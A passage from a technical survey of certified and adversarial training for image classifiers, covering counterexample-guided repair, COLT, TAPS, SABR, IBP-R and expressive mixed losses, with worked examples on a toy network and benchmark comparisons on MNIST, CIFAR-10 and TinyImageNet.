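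| Random | FGSM | 0.852 | 0.758 | 0.370 |
| Random | Certifier | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.388 |

In the table, the certifier's examples did better than those from gradient attacks in six of the nine comparisons, and their average advantage was about half a percentage point. The abstract's claim that they contribute "substantially more" is stronger than these results support. On the first two datasets, most of the gain came from adding adversarial examples of either kind.

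The certifier's advantage was consistent only on CIFAR-10, where FGSM examples gave no benefit. But FGSM used perturbation sizes (ε) between 0.05 and 0.1, while the certifier started at ε = 0.01 for BADGE and random choice. The smaller perturbations may have helped more than the certifier did.

The certifier looks for inputs that change the network's current answer, even if that answer is already wrong. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 40%, so its answers were probably wrong for most of the chosen images. It may therefore classify some of the added counterexamples correctly.

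Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that the certifier's examples work better because they are more diverse, as measured by distances between them inside the network. But the certifier's set was more diverse in all nine comparisons, including the three where FGSM gave higher accuracy, so diversity can't be the whole explanation. Each set was also measured with a different trained network, and distances inside two networks are not necessarily on the same scale.

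### Whether a certifier's counterexamples train better than PGD's

No published experiment appears to compare image classifiers trained on examples found by a certifier with ones trained on examples found by PGD, and report clean, attack and certified accuracy for both. Spiegelman and colleagues report only clean accuracy, their networks have one hidden layer of 32 or 128 neurons, and they use FGSM, a much weaker attack than PGD.

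There is better evidence that certifiers find counterexamples that attacks miss. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) presents Neurify, a certifier that also returns counterexamples. On 60 MNIST problems where Neurify had shown a violation, the Carlini–Wagner attack found counterexamples for only 43% with five random starts and 47% with 20. Neurify's developers did not train a network on these counterexamples.

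Finding more counterexamples doesn't necessarily make training more effective. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that PGD is far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one is almost ε away. The margin there may be only slightly below zero, in which case a training step on the missed counterexample would change the network very little. After the first repair of the example network, with b = 1.9, the nearest counterexamples were just beyond 0.95 and the lowest margin was −0.1.

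### Counterexample-guided synthesis and whether the loop ends

The loop is a case of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which comes from research on writing programs automatically and is also used to train controllers. A learner proposes a candidate that works on a finite list of examples. A verifier then checks the candidate on every permitted input and, if the candidate fails, adds a counterexample to the list. If there are finitely many inputs, the process must end, because each round adds a new input to the list. This argument doesn't apply to a perturbation region, which contains infinitely many points.

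Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask when the loop is still certain to end. They treat repair as the optimisation problem of finding the weights θ with the lowest loss J(θ) for which the margin is at least zero at every x in the region. Each round solves an easier problem that requires this only at the stored counterexamples. If a certifier then confirms that the resulting weights meet the requirement on the whole region, those weights also solve the full problem, because dropping requirements cannot raise the lowest possible loss.

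| Model | Set of inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst in the set | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst in the set | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst in the set | Left open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst in the set | No |
| Any, even linear | Any | Any counterexample | No |

For a linear model, the worst counterexample is always at one of the region's finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. The argument for a single neuron is similar. In a larger network, the worst point can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. The usual perturbation region therefore falls into the case where Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop terminates.

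Repairing a model with arbitrarily chosen counterexamples can fail. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as small as possible. The right answer is θ = 1. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. If the verifier returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, one repair would be enough.

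The nearest counterexample is a poor choice for the same reason. On the example network, fixing it would raise b only slightly above 1.5.

This kind of failure may be uncommon in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with two versions of a verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that found the worst. The version that found the worst often needed fewer rounds, but the one that stopped early usually finished sooner because each search was shorter. Repairing the MNIST network was faster still when they searched with PGD first and used the verifier only after PGD failed to find a counterexample. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped early, and its counterexamples could have lower margins.

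This favours using PGD for most of the repair and the certifier for the last few counterexamples and the proof. Despite the speed-up, the first counterexample isn't always good enough. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing the search to the lowest margin led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first negative value.

### Signs that the loop is failing

Testing whether retraining worked requires new searches against the retrained network, because it may classify every stored counterexample correctly while new searches succeed as often as before. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) runs this test, without a certifier, on images altered through a rendering program. Training on counterexamples from one search method raised accuracy on new ones from the same method from 0.685 to 0.910.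 For two other methods, accuracy rose from 0.547 to 0.836 and from 0.483 to 0.797. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the old examples or to one method, although accuracy on clean images fell from 0.991 to 0.978.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) describes a similar experiment with VeriVis, a program that checks whether image classifiers withstand changes to the image. Retraining on the violations VeriVis found reduced their number by up to 60.2% on ten test images. The number also fell when the training examples came from different images, which suggests that some of the improvement generalized. Even in the best case, one round of retraining left about 40% of the violations.

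Checking clean accuracy on held-out images after every round makes a fall easy to see. A fall usually means that the counterexamples have too much weight or that the network can't satisfy all the requirements at once. Under SpecRepair's rule, the weight of a persistent counterexample keeps doubling until it exceeds that of the clean data, so the procedure needs a limit on the number of rounds or on the loss of accuracy.

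The last problem is that repair is slow. SpecRepair took a median of 164 seconds to repair the region around one MNIST image and 71 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. At the MNIST rate, repairing the regions of all 60,000 training images one after another would take almost four months, even if no repair undid another. Searching without retraining is also slow. BaB-Attack's fastest average time for a successful search was 36 seconds. At that rate, one pass through the MNIST training set would take 25 days, and most of the stored examples would be stale by the end.

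Because these searches are so slow, the loop is practical only for fine-tuning. The network first goes through ordinary adversarial training. PGD then removes the counterexamples it can find, and the certifier searches only a small selection of the remaining regions.

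## Attacking inside the certifier's approximation during training

Training on real counterexamples stops helping once none are left, but the certifier may still fail. This happens on the example network at b = 2, where the proof fails because of spurious counterexamples, which no real input produces. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, Balunović and Vechev (2020) also train on such points. Their method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), runs PGD inside the certifier's relaxation of a hidden layer instead of inside the perturbation region.

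The attack doesn't have to distinguish spurious points from real ones, because either kind makes the proof fail. But correcting the network at a point no input can produce may reduce clean accuracy without making the network more robust.

### A hidden-layer attack on the example network

Let z₁ and z₂ be the outputs of the two hidden neurons, so f = b − z₁ − z₂. IBP bounds each output between 0 and 2. Starting from the center of this box, (1, 1), PGD increases both values until it reaches (2, 2), where the margin is b − 4. No input in the square produces (2, 2).

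| Where the attack searches | Worst hidden values | Margin there | b needed | Answer changes at x₁ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real inputs | (1, 1) | b − 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | (1.5, 1.5) | b − 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Interval relaxation | (2, 2) | b − 4 | 4 | 2 |

The last column gives the point on the positive x₁ axis where the network's answer changes. Raising b from 2 to 4 removes no real counterexample, but it makes the network misclassify any input of the other class that lies between 1 and 2 on that axis.

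The hidden-layer attack also can't get stuck in a flat triangle, because f is linear in z₁ and z₂. PGD can still get stuck in a deeper network, where more ReLUs follow the attacked layer.

### The stages of COLT

COLT works through the network from the input to the output:

1. Train the whole network with PGD in the perturbation region, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Freeze the first layer. For each training image, compute a relaxation of that layer's outputs, run PGD inside it, and update the later layers on the hidden values PGD returns.
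3. Freeze the next layer as well, compute the relaxation of its outputs, and repeat.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the loss for one image at stage j as

κ · [ max over z in Cⱼ of L(fⱼ(z), y) + ρⱼ · R ] + (1 − κ) · max over z in Cⱼ₋₁ of L(fⱼ₋₁(z), y) + λ · ‖θⱼ‖₁.

Cⱼ is the relaxation of layer j's outputs, fⱼ is the part of the network after that layer, and θⱼ is that part's weights, the only ones COLT still trains. R and the last term are regularisers, with strengths ρⱼ and λ. At the start of each stage, κ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the attack moves gradually from the previous layer's relaxation to the new one. COLT also uses a different perturbation size at each stage, so the user has to choose one more setting per layer.

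COLT freezes the earlier layers because it has no gradient for them. Those layers determine the shape of the relaxation, and PGD returns a point inside it. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that COLT has no rule for how the point should move when that shape changes.

### Keeping PGD inside a zonotope

PGD's projection step is easy for a box, but a hidden layer's relaxation is usually a more complicated shape, and finding its nearest point would mean solving an optimisation problem at every step. COLT avoids this by using a zonotope, which it writes as

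z = a + A·e, with every coordinate of e between −1 and 1.

Here a is the centre, and the columns of A are the directions in which z can move. At the input, a is the clean image and A is ε times the identity matrix. A linear layer with weights W and biases c changes a to Wa + c and A to WA. For an unstable ReLU, the zonotope bounds the output between two parallel lines and adds one coordinate to e that sets the position between them.

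PGD then searches over e instead of z. It clips each coordinate of e to [−1, 1], so the corresponding z always lies in the zonotope.

In the example, each ReLU's input h lies between −2 and 2, and the two lines are h/2 and h/2 + 1. The hidden values are therefore

z₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃
z₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄,

where e₁ and e₂ are simply x₁ and x₂. The gradient of the margin with respect to e is (−1, 0, −0.5, −0.5). Starting from e = 0 with α = 0.25, PGD takes four steps to reach e = (1, 0, 1, 1). The hidden values there are (1.5, 1.5) and the margin is b − 3, which is also the lowest margin the linear relaxation allows.

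For a CIFAR-10 image, e starts with 3,072 coordinates and gains one for every unstable neuron. A neuron's limits are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of A, so computing them exactly requires the whole matrix. During training, COLT estimates these sums with Cauchy random projections. A row's entries, each multiplied by an independent random number from a standard Cauchy distribution, add up to a random total whose median absolute value equals the required sum. A modest number of random vectors can therefore replace the full matrix. The estimated limits may be too narrow, which is tolerable in training but would invalidate a proof.

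### What the regularisers do

R is the sum of −l·u over the unstable neurons of the next layer, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input. This product is the area between the zonotope's two parallel lines, twice the area of the triangle relaxation. It shrinks as the limits move closer together and reaches zero when the neuron becomes stable. The other regulariser, ‖θⱼ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and smaller weights also give narrower limits. COLT penalises a layer's relaxation in the stage just before it freezes that layer, the last stage in which training can tighten it.

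Suppose the inputs to the two hidden neurons in the example were x₁ + t·x₂ and x₁ − t·x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For any t from 0 to 1, the lowest margin on the square is still b − 2. The zonotope's bound is b − 2 − t, IBP's bound is b − 2 − 2t, and each neuron adds (1 + t)² to R, so the penalty favours a small t. At t = 0 both bounds are exact and b = 2 is enough for a proof, but the network's output then doesn't depend on x₂, which may reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

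Without such a penalty, training on hidden-layer counterexamples can leave the relaxation as loose as before. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which presents a related training method, reports that strong hidden-layer counterexamples are easy to find when the relaxation is loose, and that reducing the loss on them doesn't guarantee a tighter relaxation. This happens in the example when only b can change, because raising b doesn't tighten the relaxation.

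### Certifying the result

Training with COLT doesn't by itself prove that a network is robust, because PGD can miss violations in the relaxation and the network wasn't trained on the test images. Balunović and Vechev certified their networks with mixed-integer programming. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab (2020), which released the code, warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

The published abstract of *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* reports 78.4% clean accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. The project's web page reports 78.8% and 58.1% for another version of the work, compared with an earlier best of 68.3% and 53.9%.

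### What training contributed and what the certifier contributed

Part of that improvement could come from the slow certifier rather than the training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, provide a useful check, because they compared training methods with the same network design, settings and certification procedure. CROWN-IBP is a training method that combines IBP with linear bounds, and MAAR is their own extension of COLT:

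| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 58.0% | 47.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| COLT | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| MAAR | 77.7% | 62.8% |

COLT's certified accuracy in this table is ten points above CROWN-IBP's, and the difference can't be due to the certifier. But the shared settings may not have suited IBP, which is eleven points below COLT in the table. A later IBP network, trained with a better initialisation, reached 52.85%, about eight points below COLT's published result.

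MAAR adds a penalty when the network's class probabilities vary around a training image that it misclassifies. This raised certified accuracy by 4.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3, again with the same certifier. (Elsewhere in the paper, COLT's certified accuracy is 59.6%, which would make the gain 3.2 points.)

These comparisons don't show how many of COLT's proofs needed the mixed-integer solver. Probably many did, since Mao and colleagues describe ordinary bound propagation as ineffective on COLT's networks. De Palma and colleagues report that a more precise certifier usually adds little for networks trained directly on a certifier's bounds. COLT's training and its certifier therefore depend on each other. The training leaves the network more freedom than IBP does, and only a sufficiently precise certifier can prove much of the resulting robustness.

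It's also unclear how much the hidden-layer attack itself contributed. De Palma and colleagues trained without one. Their method, IBP-R, runs PGD in an enlarged input region and penalises the area of the triangle relaxation for all neurons at once. At ε = 2/255 it reached 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy in less than a third of COLT's training time. This suggests that tightening the relaxations may matter more than searching inside them. However, they used a newer branch-and-bound certifier with up to 30 minutes per problem, which may account for the 1.5-point lead over COLT in certified accuracy.

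### TAPS

COLT's stages are slow. Mao and colleagues report that it takes almost two days to train a four-layer network. Their method, TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), trains all the layers together.

TAPS splits the network at a fixed layer. For each training image, it uses IBP to compute a box around the first part's outputs. It then runs PGD inside that box, separately for each wrong class, to find hidden values that the second part misclassifies. It puts the lowest margin found for each class into the training loss.

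Separate attacks are needed because the usual loss combines all the wrong classes. A single attack on it may settle at a point where several margins are fairly low but positive, even if another point in the box has a negative margin for one class. When Mao and colleagues used a single attack and the second part had only one ReLU layer, training collapsed and clean accuracy fell to 31%, compared with 98% for separate attacks.

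To train the first part of the network, TAPS needs to know how the hidden point would move if the limits of its box moved. PGD provides no useful derivative for this, so Mao and colleagues define an artificial one, which they call the gradient connector. For a hidden value z with limits l and u, it is

for the lower limit: max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (c(u − l)))
for the upper limit: max(0, 1 − (u − z) / (c(u − l))).

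They set c to 0.5. If l = 0 and u = 2, a hidden value of 2 depends fully on the upper limit, a value of 1.5 depends on it with strength 0.5, and a value of 1 depends on neither limit. If c were 0, only values exactly at a limit would depend on it, and the first part of the network would often receive no gradient. If c were 1, a value of 1.5 would also depend on the more distant lower limit, with strength 0.25. In their tests, the network fitted the training objective best at c = 0.5.

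On the example network with x₂'s weight set to t, the box's upper limits are both 1 + t, and the attack ends with both hidden values at those limits. The connector passes the full gradient back to the hidden layer's weights, so training can reduce t as well as raise b. COLT, by contrast, has frozen those weights by the time it attacks this layer, and before that only its regularisers encourage a tighter relaxation. The TAPS gradient also reduces the weight on x₁, but clean inputs of the other class on the right would counteract that change.

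### Why the TAPS loss is not a sound bound

A sound bound on the loss is never lower than the true worst loss in the perturbation region. IBP gives such a bound and PGD doesn't. TAPS combines the two so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular image.

The errors can go either way on the example network. With b = 1.5, the true lowest margin is −0.5. If the split comes after the hidden layer, only a linear layer remains, so PGD reaches (2, 2) and TAPS gives −2.5, the same as IBP, which makes the loss too high. If the split comes before the hidden layer, the box is the input square, and PGD started in the flat triangle gives 1.5, which makes the loss too low.

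On average, TAPS's estimates are much closer to the exact worst loss than IBP's. Mao and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to calculate the exact worst loss of a small MNIST network for every test image. SABR, a method that computes intervals on a small box around a counterexample, had a mean error about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's mean error was about a fifth of SABR's.

A more accurate loss doesn't necessarily make a network easier to certify, however. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss and give each part's gradient a weight. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they compared different weights for the TAPS part:

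| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| Combined, TAPS weight 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| Combined, TAPS weight 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| Combined, TAPS weight 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 s |

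The last two rows cover only the images that the certifier could process in two days, probably about 200 for TAPS alone. The network trained with TAPS alone withstood the attack on 94.5% of those images, but the certifier could prove it robust on only 17.5%. Attacking inside the relaxation of one layer was not enough to make this network certifiable, and adding the IBP loss provided most of the missing certified robustness.

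A stronger attack made little difference. With one restart, increasing PGD from one step to 100 raised certified accuracy only from 93.36% to 93.46%.

### Results of TAPS

Each entry in the next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from a small box around a counterexample instead of the whole perturbation region.

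| Dataset, ε | IBP | COLT | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 99.19 / 98.39 | 99.15 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 97.3 / 85.7 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 98.53 / 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 78.4 / 60.5 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 79.76 / 62.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 51.7 / 27.5 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 52.82 / 34.65 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87 | not reported | 28.34 / 20.82 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

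TAPS improves on IBP in every row, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 its advantage in certified accuracy is 0.13 points, or 13 test images. At ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy is 1.1 points higher than COLT's, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Mao and colleagues attribute their improvement over COLT to training all the layers together. That is plausible, but they took the COLT results from the original paper, which used a different certifier and smaller networks.

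COLT falls well behind IBP at the larger perturbation sizes on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Loose relaxations alone can't explain the gap, because IBP's intervals are looser than COLT's zonotopes. IBP may do better because it trains every layer to keep intervals narrow across the whole network, while COLT freezes layers one by one during training.

TAPS also depends on a precise certifier. Mao and colleagues used MN-BAB, the branch-and-bound program with constraints that cover several neurons. When they moved the split on CIFAR-10 so that PGD covered more of the network, the networks became more robust at ε = 2/255 and MN-BAB certified more images, while certifiers based on IBP and CROWN-IBP soon certified fewer. At ε = 8/255, even with MN-BAB, certified accuracy was highest when PGD covered only one ReLU layer.

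Later methods have done even better. At ε = 2/255, the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition is more than three percentage points ahead of STAPS in both clean and certified accuracy.

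## Combining counterexamples and certified bounds in one training loss

COLT and TAPS search for counterexamples inside a certifier's relaxation of a hidden layer. Several simpler methods keep the attack in the perturbation region, compute a certified bound separately, and put both into the training loss. The attack is PGD or a one-step version of it. The certifier is IBP, which doesn't affect where the attack searches.

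The two calculations err in opposite directions:

attack loss ≤ true worst loss ≤ IBP loss

Training on the attack loss alone leaves a network that is hard to prove robust. Training on the IBP loss alone makes proofs easy but lowers clean accuracy, because much of that loss comes from hidden values that no real input produces. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The PGD-trained network reached 88.67% clean accuracy, but the certifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The IBP-trained network reached 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. A network trained on a weighted sum of the two losses did better than the IBP-trained network on both measures, with 78.82% clean accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy.

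Earlier methods mixed the certified loss with the ordinary loss on clean inputs. Gowal and colleagues raised the weight on the IBP loss from 0 to 0.5 early in training. MixTrain, the 2018 paper that introduced the interval attack, computed its certified loss on a random sample of the training images in each epoch and adjusted the balance between the two losses during training. But the clean loss is computed without perturbations, so it can be far below the true worst-case loss.

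### AdvIBP: letting the gradients set the weights

*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* replaces the clean loss with an attack loss. Its method, AdvIBP, trains on

κ₁ · L(attack) + κ₂ · L(IBP),

where the attack takes one step from a random starting point. AdvIBP keeps changing the weights κ₁ and κ₂ so that reducing one loss doesn't raise the other.

If the gradients of the two losses broadly agree, AdvIBP uses the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it gives one loss priority and removes the part of that loss's gradient that would make the other loss worse. Suppose the attack loss has gradient (2, 0) and the IBP loss has gradient (−1, 1). With priority on the attack loss, the adjusted gradient is (1, 1), which is at right angles to (−1, 1). A small step against the adjusted gradient lowers the attack loss and leaves the IBP loss almost unchanged.

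AdvIBP gives priority to the attack loss when the attack has nearly converged, because the point it finds is then probably close to the worst one. The test for convergence becomes stricter as training goes on, so AdvIBP favours the attack loss early, when the IBP bounds are very loose, and the IBP loss later. It computes the weights from running averages of past gradients, since weights that depended on the current batch of images would bias the step.

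On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AdvIBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.43%. Later methods did better with one fixed weight.

### IBP-R: attacking a larger region

IBP-R, from De Palma and colleagues, never puts the IBP bound on the margin into the loss. It trains on

κ · [ max over x′ in C₊ of L(x′) + (ρ/2) · Σ(−l·u) ] + (1 − κ) · L(x) + λ · ‖θ‖₁.

C₊ is an enlarged perturbation region whose half-width is at least 1.6 times ε. The weight κ and the two penalties work as in COLT, except that the area penalty Σ(−l·u) covers every unstable neuron at once, using the bounds l and u from IBP.

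Attacking a larger region during training gives the network a positive margin at the edge of the original region, which makes up for some of the certifier's relaxation error. On the example network, an attack in a square of half-width 1.6 reaches x₁ = 1.6, where the margin is b − 3.2. Training then raises b to 3.2. A single linear bound can now prove the original square because it needs only b = 3, although IBP would still need b = 4.

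IBP-R switches off the area penalty for any image on which the attack finds a counterexample. A tighter relaxation makes robustness easier to prove, but no proof is possible for an image that has a counterexample.

IBP-R works well for small perturbations, but at ε = 8/255 its certified accuracy is only 27.55%, about seven points below that of a good IBP-trained network.

### SABR: a small certified box around the attack's point

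Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, apply IBP to only part of the perturbation region. Their method, SABR, handles each training image as follows:

1. Run PGD in the full region and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Set the half-width of a small box to τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the box on PGD's point, moving the centre inward if necessary so that the whole box stays in the region.
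4. Compute the IBP bound on the box and train on its loss.

On the example network with b = 1.5, suppose PGD ends at (1, 0.1) and λ is 0.25. The centre moves to (0.75, 0.1), so x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.15 and 0.35. The inputs to the two ReLUs are at most 1.35 and 1.15, so the bound is 1.5 − 1.35 − 1.15 = −1.0, compared with −2.5 on the whole square.

Small boxes reduce the error because IBP's intervals widen from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers multiply the average width by 10 to 100. ReLUs increase the advantage of small boxes, since most neurons in trained networks are off. For example, if a neuron's input interval is centred at −1 with a half-width of 0.5, the neuron stays off and its output is exactly 0. With a half-width of 2, its output can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Doubling the half-width to 4 triples the output interval, which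 then runs from 0 to 3.

The loss on the small box can be lower than the true worst loss, because a worse point may lie outside the box. In the example network, if PGD gets stuck at the clean input (0, 0), SABR bounds the margin by 0.5 on a box around that point, but the box does not include the failing edge.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, drop the small box and simply average the two results. Let m be the margin at the attack's point and m̲ the IBP lower bound on the margin over the whole region. Their three losses are

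CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) · m + α · m̲ )
MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(m) + α · L(m̲)
Exp-IBP: L(m)^(1 − α) · L(m̲)^α

CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. When there are several wrong classes, CC-IBP averages the margins for each class separately.

On the example network, a successful attack gives m = −0.5 and IBP gives m̲ = −2.5. With α = 0.25, CC-IBP combines them into 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × (−2.5) = −1.0. SABR also gave −1.0 with λ = 0.25, but the two methods don't generally give the same value.

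The usual two-class training loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), is 0.97 for the attack's margin and 2.58 for the IBP bound. The mixed loss is 1.24 for Exp-IBP, 1.31 for CC-IBP and 1.38 for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's loss is never the lowest of the three, so Exp-IBP needs a larger α to have a similar effect.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if the loss varies continuously with a parameter α, never decreases as α rises, and equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1. Their three losses meet this definition, as does SABR with λ as α. IBP-R doesn't, because no setting turns it into IBP training. AdvIBP doesn't either, because it sets the weights on its two losses automatically.

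They argue that expressivity matters more than the particular formula. The best support comes from later repeated runs in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP averaged certified accuracies of 63.51%, 63.54% and 63.21%. On TinyImageNet, their certified accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. Their clean accuracies were within half a point on both datasets.

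It is less clear that a loss has to be expressive to do well. In the same runs, IBP-R's certified accuracy was 2.7 points below CC-IBP's on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5 points below on TinyImageNet. Being able to weight the IBP loss heavily seems to matter mostly for large perturbations, where IBP-R does badly.

### How α changes what the network learns

For the example network with a successful attack, the mixed margin is b − 2 − 2α. If b is the only number that training can change and the penalty is the amount by which this margin falls below zero, α determines where training stops:

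| α | Mixed margin at b = 1.5 | Final b | Least work that proves the square | Answer changes at x₁ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 2 | Linear bounds with splits on neurons | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.0 | 2.5 | IBP on smaller boxes | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 | One linear bound | 1.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 4 | One IBP bound | 2 |

A larger α lets a weaker certifier finish the proof, but the higher b can lower clean accuracy.

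α also affects which parts of the network change. Suppose again that the hidden neurons receive x₁ + t·x₂ and x₁ − t·x₂. The attack's margin along the edge x₁ = 1 doesn't depend on t, so the attack loss gives training no reason to change it. The mixed margin is b − 2 − 2αt, so any α above 0 encourages a smaller t and a tighter IBP bound, and a larger α does so more strongly.

The mixture still depends on the attack. If PGD gets stuck at the clean input, the mixed margin is 1.5 − 4α. This is positive for α below 0.375, so the penalty is zero even though the network is not robust.

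In real networks, the best α depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance with α at about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and about 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, it was about 0.5 for all three. An α of 0.01 can be enough because IBP bounds on deep networks may be very loose. If the attack's margin is 1 and the IBP bound is −500, CC-IBP with α = 0.01 gives a mixed margin of about −4.

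As α rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while certified accuracy under branch and bound sometimes rose and then fell. If α is too small, the certifier can't prove much of the network's robustness. Raising it too far makes the network lose useful features, because training puts too much weight on keeping its intervals narrow.

De Palma and colleagues found that the best α is not necessarily the one whose training loss is closest to the true worst loss. They estimated the worst loss on 100 held-out images, running branch and bound for 15 seconds for each wrong class, and took the best α to be the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst loss. At 2/255, the better networks came from training losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 from training losses below it. Because branch and bound gives an upper limit on the true worst loss, only the overestimate at 2/255 is certain.

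### The methods under one set-up

Most papers compare their networks with scores copied from earlier work, which used other certifiers and less tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues therefore reran the main methods with the same seven-layer convolutional network, training program and certifier. They increased the penalty on large weights where networks overfitted. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs used batch normalisation, which rescales neurons' values using averages over a batch of images.

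Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
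| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The zeros for PGD come from only ten images per row of tests. De Palma trained his own network with PGD and certified it on 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images, so PGD-trained networks can sometimes be certified at very small ε.

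Compared with IBP, MTL-IBP substantially raises both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At the larger perturbation of 8/255, adding the attack loss recovers 5.8 points of the clean accuracy lost in IBP training but raises certified accuracy by only 0.13 points, or 13 test images. Compared with PGD training, every method in the table loses a good deal of clean accuracy to make proofs possible. MTL-IBP also has lower attack accuracy than PGD training at 2/255 (67.69% against 72.41%).

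Some of the progress reported in earlier papers came from weak baselines. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 10.4 points above IBP's in the published results, but only 8.4 points above it after both methods were retuned. At 8/255, retuning reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.13 points.

Even CTBENCH probably doesn't show every method at its best. On TinyImageNet, its SABR network is about seven points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy, but the two are level in De Palma's runs, where SABR reaches 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified accuracy. Tuning therefore seems to explain most of the gap.

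The low certified accuracies at 8/255 are also partly due to the type of network. SortNet, a specialised design that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy there, but does worse than MTL-IBP on the other two tests.

### Learning from a robust teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones and withstand more attacks. Two papers from 2026 use distillation, training a student network to imitate a PGD-trained teacher with the same architecture. An IBP term in the student's loss keeps its robustness provable.

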